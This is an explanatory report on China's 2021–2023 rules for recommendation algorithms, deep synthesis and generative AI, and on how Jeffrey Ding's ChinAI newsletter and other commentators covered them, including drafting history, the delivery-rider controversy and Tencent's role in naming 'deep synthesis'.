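# ChinAI Newsletter's coverage of China's algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules, 2021 to 2023

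## What did the three sets of rules require, and what was ChinAI?

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter, started in 2018, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence. Between 2021 and 2023, China adopted three sets of rules on algorithms and AI. The algorithm provisions cover the software that decides what a person sees in a news feed or a list of search results. The deep synthesis provisions cover the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for this. The interim measures, which were stricter in draft, cover generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three.

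### The regulator and the dates

The CAC belongs to the Communist Party as much as to the state. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022), published by a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, traces its history. The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the office in May 2011 to clean up online content, and its first director also held senior posts in party propaganda. In 2014 it took its present English name and became the staff of a new party group on cybersecurity under Xi Jinping. The party turned that group into a commission in 2018 and lists the CAC among the bodies directly under its Central Committee. Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, asked Rogier Creemers of Leiden University why the CAC counts as the world's most powerful digital institution, and he began with its link to the commission, which Xi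 chairs.

Laws of 2016 and 2021 extended the CAC's powers beyond online content to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In July 2021 the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after the company raised US$4.4 billion in New York. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The draft algorithm provisions came out eight weeks after the DiDi review began.

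Each set of rules has several dates, and writers cite different ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) is dated 31 December 2021 but went online on 4 January 2022. Its deep synthesis rules, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), are dated 25 November 2022 and went online on 11 December. *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2023), dates the draft's release to 28 January 2022.

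| Rules | Draft released | Date on final text | Published | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

The CAC issued every draft alone, and other departments signed the final versions with it. The industry and public security ministries signed both the algorithm and deep synthesis provisions, and the market regulator also signed the algorithm provisions. Six other bodies signed the generative AI measures with the CAC, including the ministries of education and of science and technology.

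### The algorithm provisions

In the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (*Translation*, 2022), Article 2 uses "algorithmic recommendation" to cover algorithms that personalise, rank, filter or generate information, as well as those that dispatch work and make decisions. The same rules therefore govern both a video feed and the system that sends a courier to the next address.

Article 17 gives users most of their control. A provider must offer either a version of the service that ignores the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete their tags, the labels for interests and traits that the system uses to sort them. The August 2021 draft, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) in *Translation*, would also have let users revise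 their tags and banned "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final text has neither provision.

Article 20 covers people whose work an algorithm assigns. Platforms must protect their rights to pay, rest and holidays, and must "establish and perfect" the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, working time and rewards. The article sets no minimum pay or maximum hours. Another article forbids unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The rules also impose separate duties towards minors and the elderly.

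Other articles serve the state's interest in what people read. Providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" (Article 6), which in official usage means content in keeping with the party's values. Article 11 requires such content to appear on front pages and in hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows, but Article 14 forbids providers to use algorithms to manipulate topic lists or control hot searches. Because Article 11 obliges providers to intervene by hand in the same lists, the two articles are compatible only if the offence is steering opinion for a company's own purposes.

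The penalties vary by article. A provider that offers no off switch or fails to register risks a warning and an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about US$14,000). The provisions set no fine of their own for breaches of the articles on workers and on mainstream values, and refer the authorities to other laws.

Articles 24 to 26 are the legal basis of the algorithm registry, the CAC system in which certain providers must file details of their algorithms. The duty applies to providers of services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", which the provisions do not define. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to make public.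 If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, and the provider must then display the number on its site or app. The text allows the authorities to refuse a filing only if the documents are incomplete. As written, filing is therefore a notification after launch, not a licence, though the same providers must also undergo a security assessment under Article 27.

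### The deep synthesis provisions

The CAC's January 2022 draft, which Creemers (2022) translated into English in *Translation*, counted "question-and-answer dialogues" as deep synthesis, so it covered chatbots ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final definition keeps these dialogues, along with synthetic voices, generated music, face swaps, image generation and digital characters. The translation site China Law Translate produced the English text in *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

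Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark to everything their users generate or edit, without interfering with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label for services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". These include services that produce text written in imitation of a person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, or realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that significantly alters content. For the remaining services, Article 17 only requires providers to offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide either kind of mark.

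A provider must verify users' identities, for instance by mobile phone or identity card number, before letting them publish anything (Article 9). It must also review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by machine or by hand.

Article 14 requires the provider of a tool that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. The provider does not have to get the consent itself. Article 15 requires the provider to ensure a security assessment is done for any tool that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, and for tools that produce objects or scenes touching on national security or the nation's image. The provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire a professional body. Article 20 also requires an assessment for any new product or function able to sway public opinion.

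Article 19 expanded the registry by requiring deep synthesis providers with influence over public opinion, and the companies that supply them with technical support, to file under the algorithm provisions. The draft would have required every deep synthesis provider to file, and would have required conspicuous labels on all the listed services, whether or not they might mislead anyone. The CAC had therefore already narrowed one set of rules between draft and final text before it turned to generative AI.

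### Generative AI: the draft and the interim measures

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) provide an English version of the April 2023 draft measures in *Translation*. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides the final version, again in China Law Translate's wording. The draft and final versions differ most in their scope and their requirements on truthfulness.

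| Point | Draft measures, in Huang and colleagues | Interim measures, in AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (Article 2 in both) | Apply to "research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" | Exempt bodies that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" |
| Training data (Article 7(4) in both) | Providers must be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take effective measures to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data" |
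| Outputs (Article 4(4), then 4(5)) | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |

The interim measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a model, or a firm can run one for its own staff, outside these rules. The size of this concession depends on how one reads the draft. In the English version, the rules cover research and public services as separate activities. The Chinese sentence can also mean that they cover only those who develop or use such products to serve the public, in which case the exemption made an existing limit explicit.

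The changes on data and outputs are clearer. Different teams translated the two texts into English, so the change from "veracity" to "truth" is not meaningful, but the change in verbs is. A developer who trains a model on a vast amount of text cannot ensure that all of it is true, and chatbots regularly produce false statements. Under the draft, one wrong answer would have been a breach. The interim measures instead require a provider to show that it took effective steps towards accuracy, and for outputs Article 4(5) adds that the steps should suit the type of service.

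Article 4(1) keeps the political requirements. It requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, along with "fake and harmful information" that other laws prohibit. A false answer can therefore still be unlawful if another law prohibits it.

The drafters also relaxed other duties. Under the draft, any service offered to the public needed a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch. Article 17 of the interim measures requires both only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the test that the registry already used. The interim measures also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced forbidden content, and the fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The Library of Congress (2023), in *China*, reported the removal of the fine and of the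 clause making providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. The wording of that clause is indeed gone, but Article 7(1) still requires data and foundation models "that have lawful sources".

*China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) came out on the same day as the interim measures and compared them with the draft. Jia and Wang took the changes as a sign that decision-makers wanted to balance development and security, and noted that Premier Li Qiang had met the leading internet companies the day before. They also noted that the measures dropped the draft's requirement for users' real identities, and concluded that people could now technically use the services anonymously. They overlooked the deep synthesis provisions, which remained in force, cover question-and-answer systems, and deny publishing services to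 unverified users under Article 9. The interim measures themselves rely on those provisions for labelling images and video.

### Ding and the newsletter

ChinAI grew out of Ding's research at Oxford, as he explained in a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He was taking a master's degree in international relations when the new Centre for the Governance of AI there advertised for interns, preferably ones who knew Chinese. While writing a report on China's AI development, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had used, including a 500-page book on the country's AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. He translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues, and the emails became a weekly newsletter.

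At the time of that interview, shortly before ChinAI's third anniversary, Ding was a doctoral student at Oxford and a predoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. By the fourth anniversary, in 2022, he was a postdoctoral fellow at the same centre. By February 2023 he was an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, according to a biography from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China.

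A typical issue centres on a feature translation, a Chinese article that Ding summarises, with a link to a full English translation. The fourth-anniversary issue of ChinAI, on programmers who lose their jobs at 35, follows this format. Ding introduces the article and its source, a WeChat account on internet governance run by a business magazine. He then gives key takeaways, some with direct quotations, and links to the full translation. The issue closes with "Four to Forward", a short list of pieces that Ding recommends but has not necessarily translated. Readers could find the rules themselves in English at DigiChina and China Law Translate.

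ChinAI had just over 10,000 subscribers, according to the anniversary issue. More than 180 of them paid, as a voluntary tip, but everyone received the same content. The USCC biography lists more than 12,000 subscribers in February 2023, and Ding's ChinaFile page, last updated on 2 June 2023, lists more than 14,000. Ding had mixed feelings about growth. In the anniversary issue he defended "slow news" and deliberately unglamorous topics, and wrote that a newsletter with a single dominant voice could do harm if it became too big.

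The format reflects a bet that Ding describes in the notes to the audio edition of *ChinAI Newsletter*: on many questions, the best-informed people are "Chinese people themselves who are sharing their insights in Chinese". He grants that journalists and China specialists also have useful things to offer. The Chinese sources he has in mind include government departments, think tanks, the press and independent online writers. Well-informed sources may not be candid, however, since Chinese commentators on the CAC's rules publish on platforms that the CAC regulates.

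## What did ChinAI publish on the rules and the technologies they covered?

Ding's translations on these subjects include a feature on people trying to escape recommendation algorithms, an article on face-swapping in a web series, a Tencent white paper and a newspaper report on an AI portrait app. None is mainly about the rules. Ding referred readers to other people's work on the draft algorithm provisions.

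### Recommendation algorithms: ChinAI #157

ChinAI issue #157, *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society*, appeared in September 2021, the month after the CAC released the draft algorithm provisions. Its feature translation, from the Chinese non-fiction platform Truman Story, follows members of "Anti-Technology Dependence", a group on Douban, a site where people review books and films and join discussion groups. The group began in May 2021 and had nearly 16,000 members within a few months. Ding noted that Chinese internet users spent an average of 5.1 hours a day on apps in the second quarter of 2021, 24 minutes more than two years earlier.

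One member, Xia Xi, used to analyse data and now drives about 100 kilometres a day around Shanghai to test self-driving cars. She suspects apps of listening to her conversations, and she rechecks every app's permissions after each phone update. She shares an online shopping account with her partner and mother-in-law, which makes it hard for the platform to profile the account's owner. Ding translates the phrase for such methods as "roundabout tactics". On eavesdropping, the article cites a video in which the online publication Huxiu says that recorded conversations are of little use for targeting advertisements but very useful for research on voice technology.

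Chen Zi gave up personalised feeds because, despite all the information they brought her, "her world had not become bigger". She now gets her news through RSS, which delivers whatever her chosen sources publish. When an event interests her, she looks it up in the hot searches on the microblog Weibo, reads opinions on Douban, and then searches WeChat for an article that explains it clearly. She records the event in a table and ticks a column if she wants to keep following it.

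State media had also complained about narrow feeds. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes three articles that the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, ran on its website in September 2017. One accused recommendation algorithms of trapping readers in an "information cocoon", and another demanded that platforms have an "editor-in-chief". Chen Zi wanted to be her own editor instead. Her method also relies on the hot-search list in place of a personalized feed, and Article 11 of the final provisions requires companies to tailor that list partly to the party's values.

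Another member, Stan, uses Weibo and Douban only through a web browser, where the slower interface makes it harder to scroll endlessly. The group's founder, A' Bi, a graduate student in Changsha, started it after reading a paper on how algorithms constrain food delivery workers. She once had to hide her phone to read or study. She describes a member who deleted social media apps and became anxious about missing the topics of the day. She thinks most people do not need to keep up with current events, and that their real fear may be that those around them will leave them behind.

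The final provisions would help some of these people more than others. Article 17 lets users turn off personalised feeds, which is a simpler way out for Chen Zi, and the right to delete tags serves the same purpose as Xia Xi's shared account. Turning off personalisation does less for Stan, since a feed can be endless without being personal. All of these rights depend on the platform's cooperation, whereas a shared account or a slow browser does not. Because these few people came from a group devoted to resisting technology, their accounts show what some users were doing before they had a legal right to turn anything off, but not how common their worries were.

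Ding's comments were mostly about Douban and his own habits. He thought Douban probably had more influence, relative to its coverage in English, than any other Chinese technology platform, and admitted he had neglected it. He noted that its groups could be places of political conflict, and cited a recent crackdown on feminist groups there. He told readers he had deleted Instagram the year before and hoped to start using Twitter only in a browser, like Stan. He presented the group's problem as one his readers shared, and asked them for their own tactics.

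Ding's summary of the article does not mention the draft provisions. In the recommended links at the end, he marks DigiChina's expert commentary on them by Helen Toner, Rogier Creemers and Paul Triolo as a "should-read" and links to DigiChina's full translation. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) had published that translation the day the CAC released the text, so Ding had little reason to produce another. Articles by Chinese legal scholars on the provisions reached English readers through CSIS, a Washington think tank.

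### Face-swapping and the Tencent white paper

Ding had translated material on deepfakes well before the CAC drafted the deep synthesis provisions. The debate over deepfakes in China began in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from the 1994 television series *Legend of the Condor Heroes* in which he had put the actress Yang Mi's face on another performer. Sheehan writes that the user took the clip down within two days and apologised. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee announced amendments to the civil code that banned using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness.

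That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November, the CAC and two other departments issued rules that required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao, and notes that they didn't make clear which applications they covered.

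The article that Ding translated, *First Appearance of AI Face-Swapping in Chinese Web Series* (Li and Xu, 2020), was written for the technology outlet Synced the following spring. It describes how the producer of a fantasy drama, *Love of Thousand Years*, used AI to replace the face of Liu Lu, who played a minor character, with that of another actress, Zhang Dingding. Liu had got into trouble with the authorities for carrying more cans of flammable compressed gas than the rules allowed. Mango TV ended her contract, and she was reportedly put on a list of "bad artists". The producer swapped her face to keep the authorities from suppressing the series.

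Viewers ridiculed the distorted face, the stiff expressions and the neck that did not match the head, and some watched the series only to see them. Li and Xu blame the poor result on money and immature technology. They cite an entertainment account's estimate that replacing a face by hand costs a few hundred thousand yuan per minute of film, compared with about 15,000 yuan with AI. Amateurs had produced better results, but slowly. The maker of the Yang Mi clip needed about a week, a powerful computer and rented servers to produce a few minutes of video.

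The article also describes a black market in pornographic face swaps. Some sellers supplied software and tutorials, others made videos to order, and others sold finished videos, mostly with the faces of well-known Chinese actresses. One video cost 2 yuan and a package of 150 cost 100 yuan, less than US$15. Li and Xu also saw risks for ordinary users. Zao's privacy agreement gave the app the right to use uploaded photos, and criminals could use a person's photo to fake a kidnapping and demand money from the parents.

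Despite this, Li and Xu concluded that the technology was neither good nor bad in itself, and counted the replacement of a "problem" actress among its positive uses. That is the producer's point of view, since the same technique made it easier to remove Liu from work she had already done. The commercial appeal has lasted. New Lines Magazine's later article *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*, about an AI-generated performer named Lili, mentions the episode and notes that such actors attract companies partly because they cannot get caught up in scandals.

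Ding translated much of Li and Xu's article in full and briefly summarized other passages, including those on Liu's dismissal and on how face-swapping works. His only addition to the translation was a note identifying the Yang Mi clip.

Tencent made a much more favourable case for the technology. The company owns WeChat, the messaging and payment app used by much of China, as well as streaming platforms, a film studio and successful online games. On 10 July 2020, it launched a white paper on its plans for AI at a conference in Shanghai. Tencent (2020) also announced several products that day, including AI platforms for entertainment, for broadcasters and for reviewing content. It therefore stood to earn money from both making synthetic media and checking content.

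Ding translated the white paper with another China scholar, Caroline Meinhardt. Hao (2020) reported on their translation for *MIT Technology Review* within three weeks of the launch, in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*. Tencent described deepfake technology as "not just about 'faking' and 'deceiving,' but a highly creative and groundbreaking technology". It urged regulators to "be prudent" and not to clamp down on the possible benefits.

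*Deepfakes for Good*, a summary by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the uses Tencent had in mind. Film-makers had created doubles of dead actors and matched performers' lips to dialogue in other languages. Online shops let customers see themselves in different clothes. Project Revoice recreated the voices of people who could no longer speak because of illnesses such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. The list also includes Zao, the app whose privacy terms had worried Li and Xu four months earlier.

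The white paper did accept that some regulation was necessary to prevent abuse. In the launch speech, Si (2020), the head of Tencent's in-house policy institute, similarly conceded that AI in general needed laws and ethical norms to keep it controllable and reliable. By then Tencent was already promoting synthetic voices to the public while asking regulators for patience. Si did not mention deepfakes but praised Ai Ling, a virtual singer that Tencent had launched that June and that could sing with human emotion.

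### How "deep synthesis" entered the rules

The term "deep synthesis" comes from a report on AI-generated content that Tencent's policy institute, the Tencent Research Institute, published in May 2020, two months before the white paper. The report had the term in its title, and Sheehan found that the phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. The institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to apply the word "deepfake" to everything that AI generates, and argued that the word stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral name that would also cover uses in entertainment, education and health care.

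The institute discussed the dangers of fraud, misinformation and interference in elections, and it surveyed American, European and Chinese attempts at regulation. But it insisted that deep synthesis "won't erode truth in society" and advised governments not to rush. Sheehan considers the report both well researched and self-serving, and agrees that the new term suited the subject better, since much of what people were calling deepfakes involved no deception. *Deepfakes for Good* gives the white paper's term as "deepfake synthesis", which is probably a translation of the same Chinese phrase, so some English readers may have seen the new term with the word "deepfake" still in it.

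In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline for legal work that still called for rules on "deepfakes". The CAC's draft rules of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" instead. The older word appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the draft was a response to the Central Committee's call.

How the change came about is unknown. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the term, or that the drafters may have picked it up from policy discussions. Either is plausible, because the CAC relied heavily on outside experts and had regular contact with companies. In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. In January 2020, the committee invited companies to describe their tools for making or detecting deepfakes and to offer recommendations.

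The new name may also have worked against Tencent by widening the rules. To show how useful the technology was, the institute's report had described many kinds of generated content that nobody would call a deepfake. The CAC adopted this broad definition along with the name, so rules that began with face swaps came to cover AI-generated text and image enhancement as well. In Sheehan's reading, Tencent may have helped produce a milder but broader regulation, though he allows that the regulators may have intended a wide scope all along.

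A detail in the face-swapping article supports the second explanation. Li and Xu mention draft measures on data security that the CAC and other departments released in May 2019, a year before the institute's report. The draft would have required anyone who used AI to generate news, blog posts, forum posts or comments to mark them as "synthesized". So the CAC was already considering machine-written text, and already using the word "synthesized", before Tencent proposed the term "deep synthesis". Tencent's clearest contribution was to replace a word that implied deceit, and its influence on the scope of the rules is much less certain.

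### Generative AI: ChinAI #234

The narrated issues in the newsletter's audio edition begin with #232, of 7 August 2023, so they do not show what Ding published when the CAC released the draft interim measures in April or the final text in July, or around the dates of the two earlier sets of rules. Issue #232 led with a translated history of large AI models in Wudaokou, a student district of Beijing. On 14 August, the day before the interim measures took effect, #233 opened with Ding's criticism of new American limits on investment in Chinese technology. He argued that the United States gains more from promoting its own technology than from protecting it. Issue #235, on 28 August, featured a Huxiu report on how Chinese doctors and medical experts were reacting to large language models.

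Issue #234, *The (Privacy) Cost of Being Fabulous?*, is the closest to the concerns of the rules. It appeared on 21 August, six days after the measures took effect, and covers Miaoya Camera, or "Fabulous Duck", an app that generates portraits. Users upload 21 photographs of their face, and the app creates a digital double from them. The issue translates an article by the Privacy Guard Team of the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, which has links to a research centre on the protection of personal information. Ding recommends the team's public account as a must for anyone interested in data protection in China. Drawing on the article, he asks what happens to the facial data after the upload, and his subtitle refers to a "backlash" over its collection.

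The app was cheap and very popular. According to Yicai Global's *China's Newest AIGC Hype Is About Youku's USD1.40 Miaoya Camera*, it was a product of the video platform Youku and cost 9.9 yuan for a set of portraits in historical dress or in the style of film and television characters. One customer waited an hour and 45 minutes behind almost 400 other people. Youku launched the app on 17 July, four days after the CAC published the interim measures. On 20 July it changed the user agreement to restrict its own use of uploaded photographs.

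Youku had therefore changed its terms before the interim measures applied. Three days is very fast for a company to rewrite its user agreement, and public criticism is a more likely cause than rules that would not take effect for almost four more weeks. However, the deep synthesis provisions already applied, including the security assessment for face-editing tools.

Those provisions deal less directly with the complaint that Ding highlighted. Their consent rule, in Article 14, protects an actress whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic video, but it adds little for customers who upload their own faces and then worry about what the company will do with them, as Zao's users did in 2019. The interim measures are relevant to part of that worry, because a provider that trained its models on customers' portraits would have to meet the lawful-sources test in Article 7. Customers can read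 in a revised user agreement what the company promises to do with their photographs, but the agreement gives them no way to check that it does so.

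## How did Chinese and Western readings of the rules differ?

Chinese and Western commentators differed most over the purpose of the algorithm provisions. Commentators also disagreed about who shaped the rules and how much they burdened companies, but less along national lines, and some Chinese critics and Western analysts made the same points.

### What the algorithm provisions were for

Wang Ying, a legal scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, makes the fullest Chinese case that the provisions protect users. "Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage", Wang Ying's paper, which CSIS translated, sorts algorithmic harm into labelling, manipulation and discrimination. Labelling occurs, for instance, when an app records a user's taste for vulgar content and keeps supplying more of it. Manipulation covers both "information cocoons" and the pressure that delivery platforms put on their riders. The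 main example of discrimination is "big data swindling", in which a platform uses what it knows about customers to charge them different prices. In a 2020 survey that Wang Ying cites, 73 percent of respondents opposed this practice. Wang Ying argues that because platforms know so much more than their users, the law has to restrain the platforms and also give users powers such as the off switch and control over their tags.

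Chen Bing, who directs a competition law centre at Nankai University, was more concerned with the platforms' power. Chen's article, also translated by CSIS, starts with a lawsuit that the video company iQIYI brought against ByteDance. ByteDance's news app Toutiao had recommended clips that users had cut from iQIYI's hit drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. A Beijing court ordered ByteDance to pay 2 million yuan, holding that a company that recommends videos owes more care than one that only stores them.

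Chen Bing accepts this reasoning but worries about censorship, though only by companies. A platform with a heavier duty to check content also gains more control over what people may share, and may delete lawful material to save itself trouble. Chen Bing therefore wants platforms to publish their content review standards and not to "excessively censor" users to cut compliance costs.

Sara Bundtzen, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, saw the provisions as an instrument of the state. In *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally* (2022), she accused China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance". She granted that the European Union's Digital Services Act also aimed for user control, transparency and audits. But a Chinese user who turns off personalised recommendations still gets a feed that has to promote the party's idea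 of "positive energy". Officials can also inspect tags, keywords and algorithm logs, which could help them track the public mood. In April 2022 the CAC began a campaign, due to run until early December, in which it required companies to correct their own algorithms and carried out on-site inspections.

Bundtzen is right about the limits of user choice, and the Chinese articles contain no answer to her argument. Her word "hijacking" is less apt, because the CAC stated its political aims openly. Wang Ying quotes the CAC's explanation of the provisions, which lists "ideological security" alongside fairness and users' rights. A March 2022 CAC article, translated in CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, gives national security risk as the reason services able to sway public opinion must register.

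Her account also leaves some articles unexplained, such as the ban on unfair pricing and couriers' right to rest, neither of which helps with censorship. She quotes a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" as part of the final text, although the CAC had removed it. Wang Ying noticed the deletion and approved of it, arguing that the phrase was too vague to apply.

The three specialists who commented on the August 2021 draft in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) held views between these positions. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, came closest to the Chinese scholars. He traced the draft to a backlash against Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms, whose "predatory business practices" had made regulators want to protect consumers. He also thought regulators wanted to prevent online life from having harmful social effects, and he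 connected this aim with Xi Jinping's message that technology companies must benefit society.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University thought much of the draft was common sense and some of it was specific to China's controlled information environment. She was more interested in whether the new user rights could work. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, learns mostly from which videos people watch and for how long, so deleting a few tags would change little. Turning off personalisation altogether would work, but she doubted many people would want to, because the recommendations make the app enjoyable.

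Rogier Creemers's reading accounts for most of the text. He treated the protection of consumers and workers as a real trend in Chinese law. He also pointed out that the draft extended content control beyond deleting and publishing material to the order in which people see it. In an interview the next month, China Media Project's *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021), he played down how much new power this gave the state, saying that it could already intervene fairly easily and that the rules mainly supplied a clear procedure.

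Creemers also noticed that the draft did not apply to government bodies. Wang Ying's article begins with a list of places where people meet algorithms, including "AI-assisted sentencing" and security monitoring, but does not mention those two again. Jian Xu of Deakin University likewise found that Chinese regulators demand transparency from platforms and industry but not from algorithms used in government decisions. Sheehan says the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state.

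Sheehan's history also suggests that the rules on content reflect the original motive, and that the drafters added most of the user rights and business rules along the way. The same document can therefore support both readings.

### Who shaped the rules

Sheehan rejects the common belief that China's leaders hand down its AI rules. His best evidence is Article 20, on workers, which he traces to a magazine article. The provision has no obvious connection with online content, the CAC's usual concern.

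*Renwu* ("People") published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" on 8 September 2020, after six months of research, and the left-wing collective Chuang translated it into English within about two months. In Chuang's translation (2020), a former station manager for Meituan, one of the two companies that dominate food delivery in China, recalls how the system kept cutting the time allowed. The limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders could lose pay or even their jobs for late deliveries, so they ran red lights and rode against the traffic. A rider in Shanghai estimated that he would complete half as many orders if he obeyed the traffic laws.

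Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called this behaviour an "inverse algorithm". Riders broke the rules to meet their time limits, and the system kept shortening the limits. She considered the shrinking limits the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Sheehan notes that the magazine drew heavily on several years of work by Sun and other Chinese sociologists, who built on American research.

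The article had 3.16 million views through its original link on Weibo alone. Meituan responded the next day by giving riders eight minutes of leeway. Its rival Ele.me let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as shifting responsibility to customers. In a November 2020 post, the CAC urged companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms".

In July 2021 seven government agencies told delivery platforms to set time limits with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. Pekingnology, a newsletter that like ChinAI translates Chinese documents, published the full text in English under the title *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, which refers to the fall in Meituan's share price that followed. A month later the CAC included protections for workers in its draft algorithm provisions.

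People who had advised on the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to the worker protections, which the sequence of events alone would not prove. Wang Ying likewise introduces Article 20 with the *Renwu* story, and hopes that workers will no longer have to depend on "viral online essays" for protection. On the day the draft came out, Creemers had linked it to press coverage of riders.

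Outsiders may have influenced the algorithm registry too. Sheehan found that the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. One expert the CAC consulted on the provisions pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, though China's registry covers companies' algorithms instead.

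The top-down view still explains a good deal. The *People's Daily* articles against recommendation algorithms came three years before *Renwu* wrote about riders, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In its December 2020 outline, the Central Committee called for rules on both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Outsiders could add to rules that the party already wanted. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, and its complaint suited a government that was already moving against large technology companies and would soon make "common prosperity" a slogan.

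Chuang cites a China Labor Bulletin count in which strikes by food delivery riders rose from 10 in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* describes the arrest of an organiser surnamed Chen, who ran 16 WeChat groups for 8,000 riders in Beijing. The authorities charged him with "picking quarrels", a common charge against people whose speech they dislike. Sheehan sees a pattern in which the state arrests protest organisers while passing rules to address their grievances.

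Xu says China regulates algorithms through the same "state-centric multilateral model" that it uses for the internet. The riders' story fits this model, because journalists and scholars could influence the text of the rules, but the state decided who was allowed to press for them.

The effect on riders is less clear. An engineering manager at a delivery company told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan said in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not measure whether working conditions improved, and the anecdotes he heard suggested that the job was still exhausting and insecure.

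### How heavily the rules weighed on companies

Chinese lawyers criticized the April 2023 draft measures on generative AI in much the same way as Western analysts did. The consultancy China Policy collected the lawyers' views in an English summary, *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*. Wang Ran of Tianjin University Law School doubted that China needed the new rules, since they so closely resembled existing ones on algorithms and deep synthesis. Wang also objected to the ban on profiling users, which nearly every online service does.

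Other critics objected to particular duties. Zhang Ping of Peking University thought it impractical to make developers verify the accuracy of their training data. Zan Lingxiao, who works in a prosecutor's office, argued that the law should punish people who use AI to spread falsehoods rather than require the data and outputs to be true. Wang Bin of Nankai University considered any such rules premature, because a young industry has to be allowed some mistakes.

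Some Chinese experts took the other side. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, warned that AI could manipulate its users and so threaten the state. The AI ethics researcher Zeng Yi wanted development to slow down because regulators were always catching up. Chinese experts evidently felt free to tell the CAC that its draft was too strict or too lax, but none of those in the summary objected to the draft's political content rules.

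DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum held the same month, also discussed the overlap that bothered Wang Ran. Sheehan wrote there that the deep synthesis provisions already covered almost exactly the same uses. He explained that the CAC had written those provisions with fake video and audio in mind, and ChatGPT had made text the more urgent problem. He called this the "whack-a-mole" weakness of writing separate rules for each application. The advantage of this approach was speed, because the CAC could reuse tools such as the registry.

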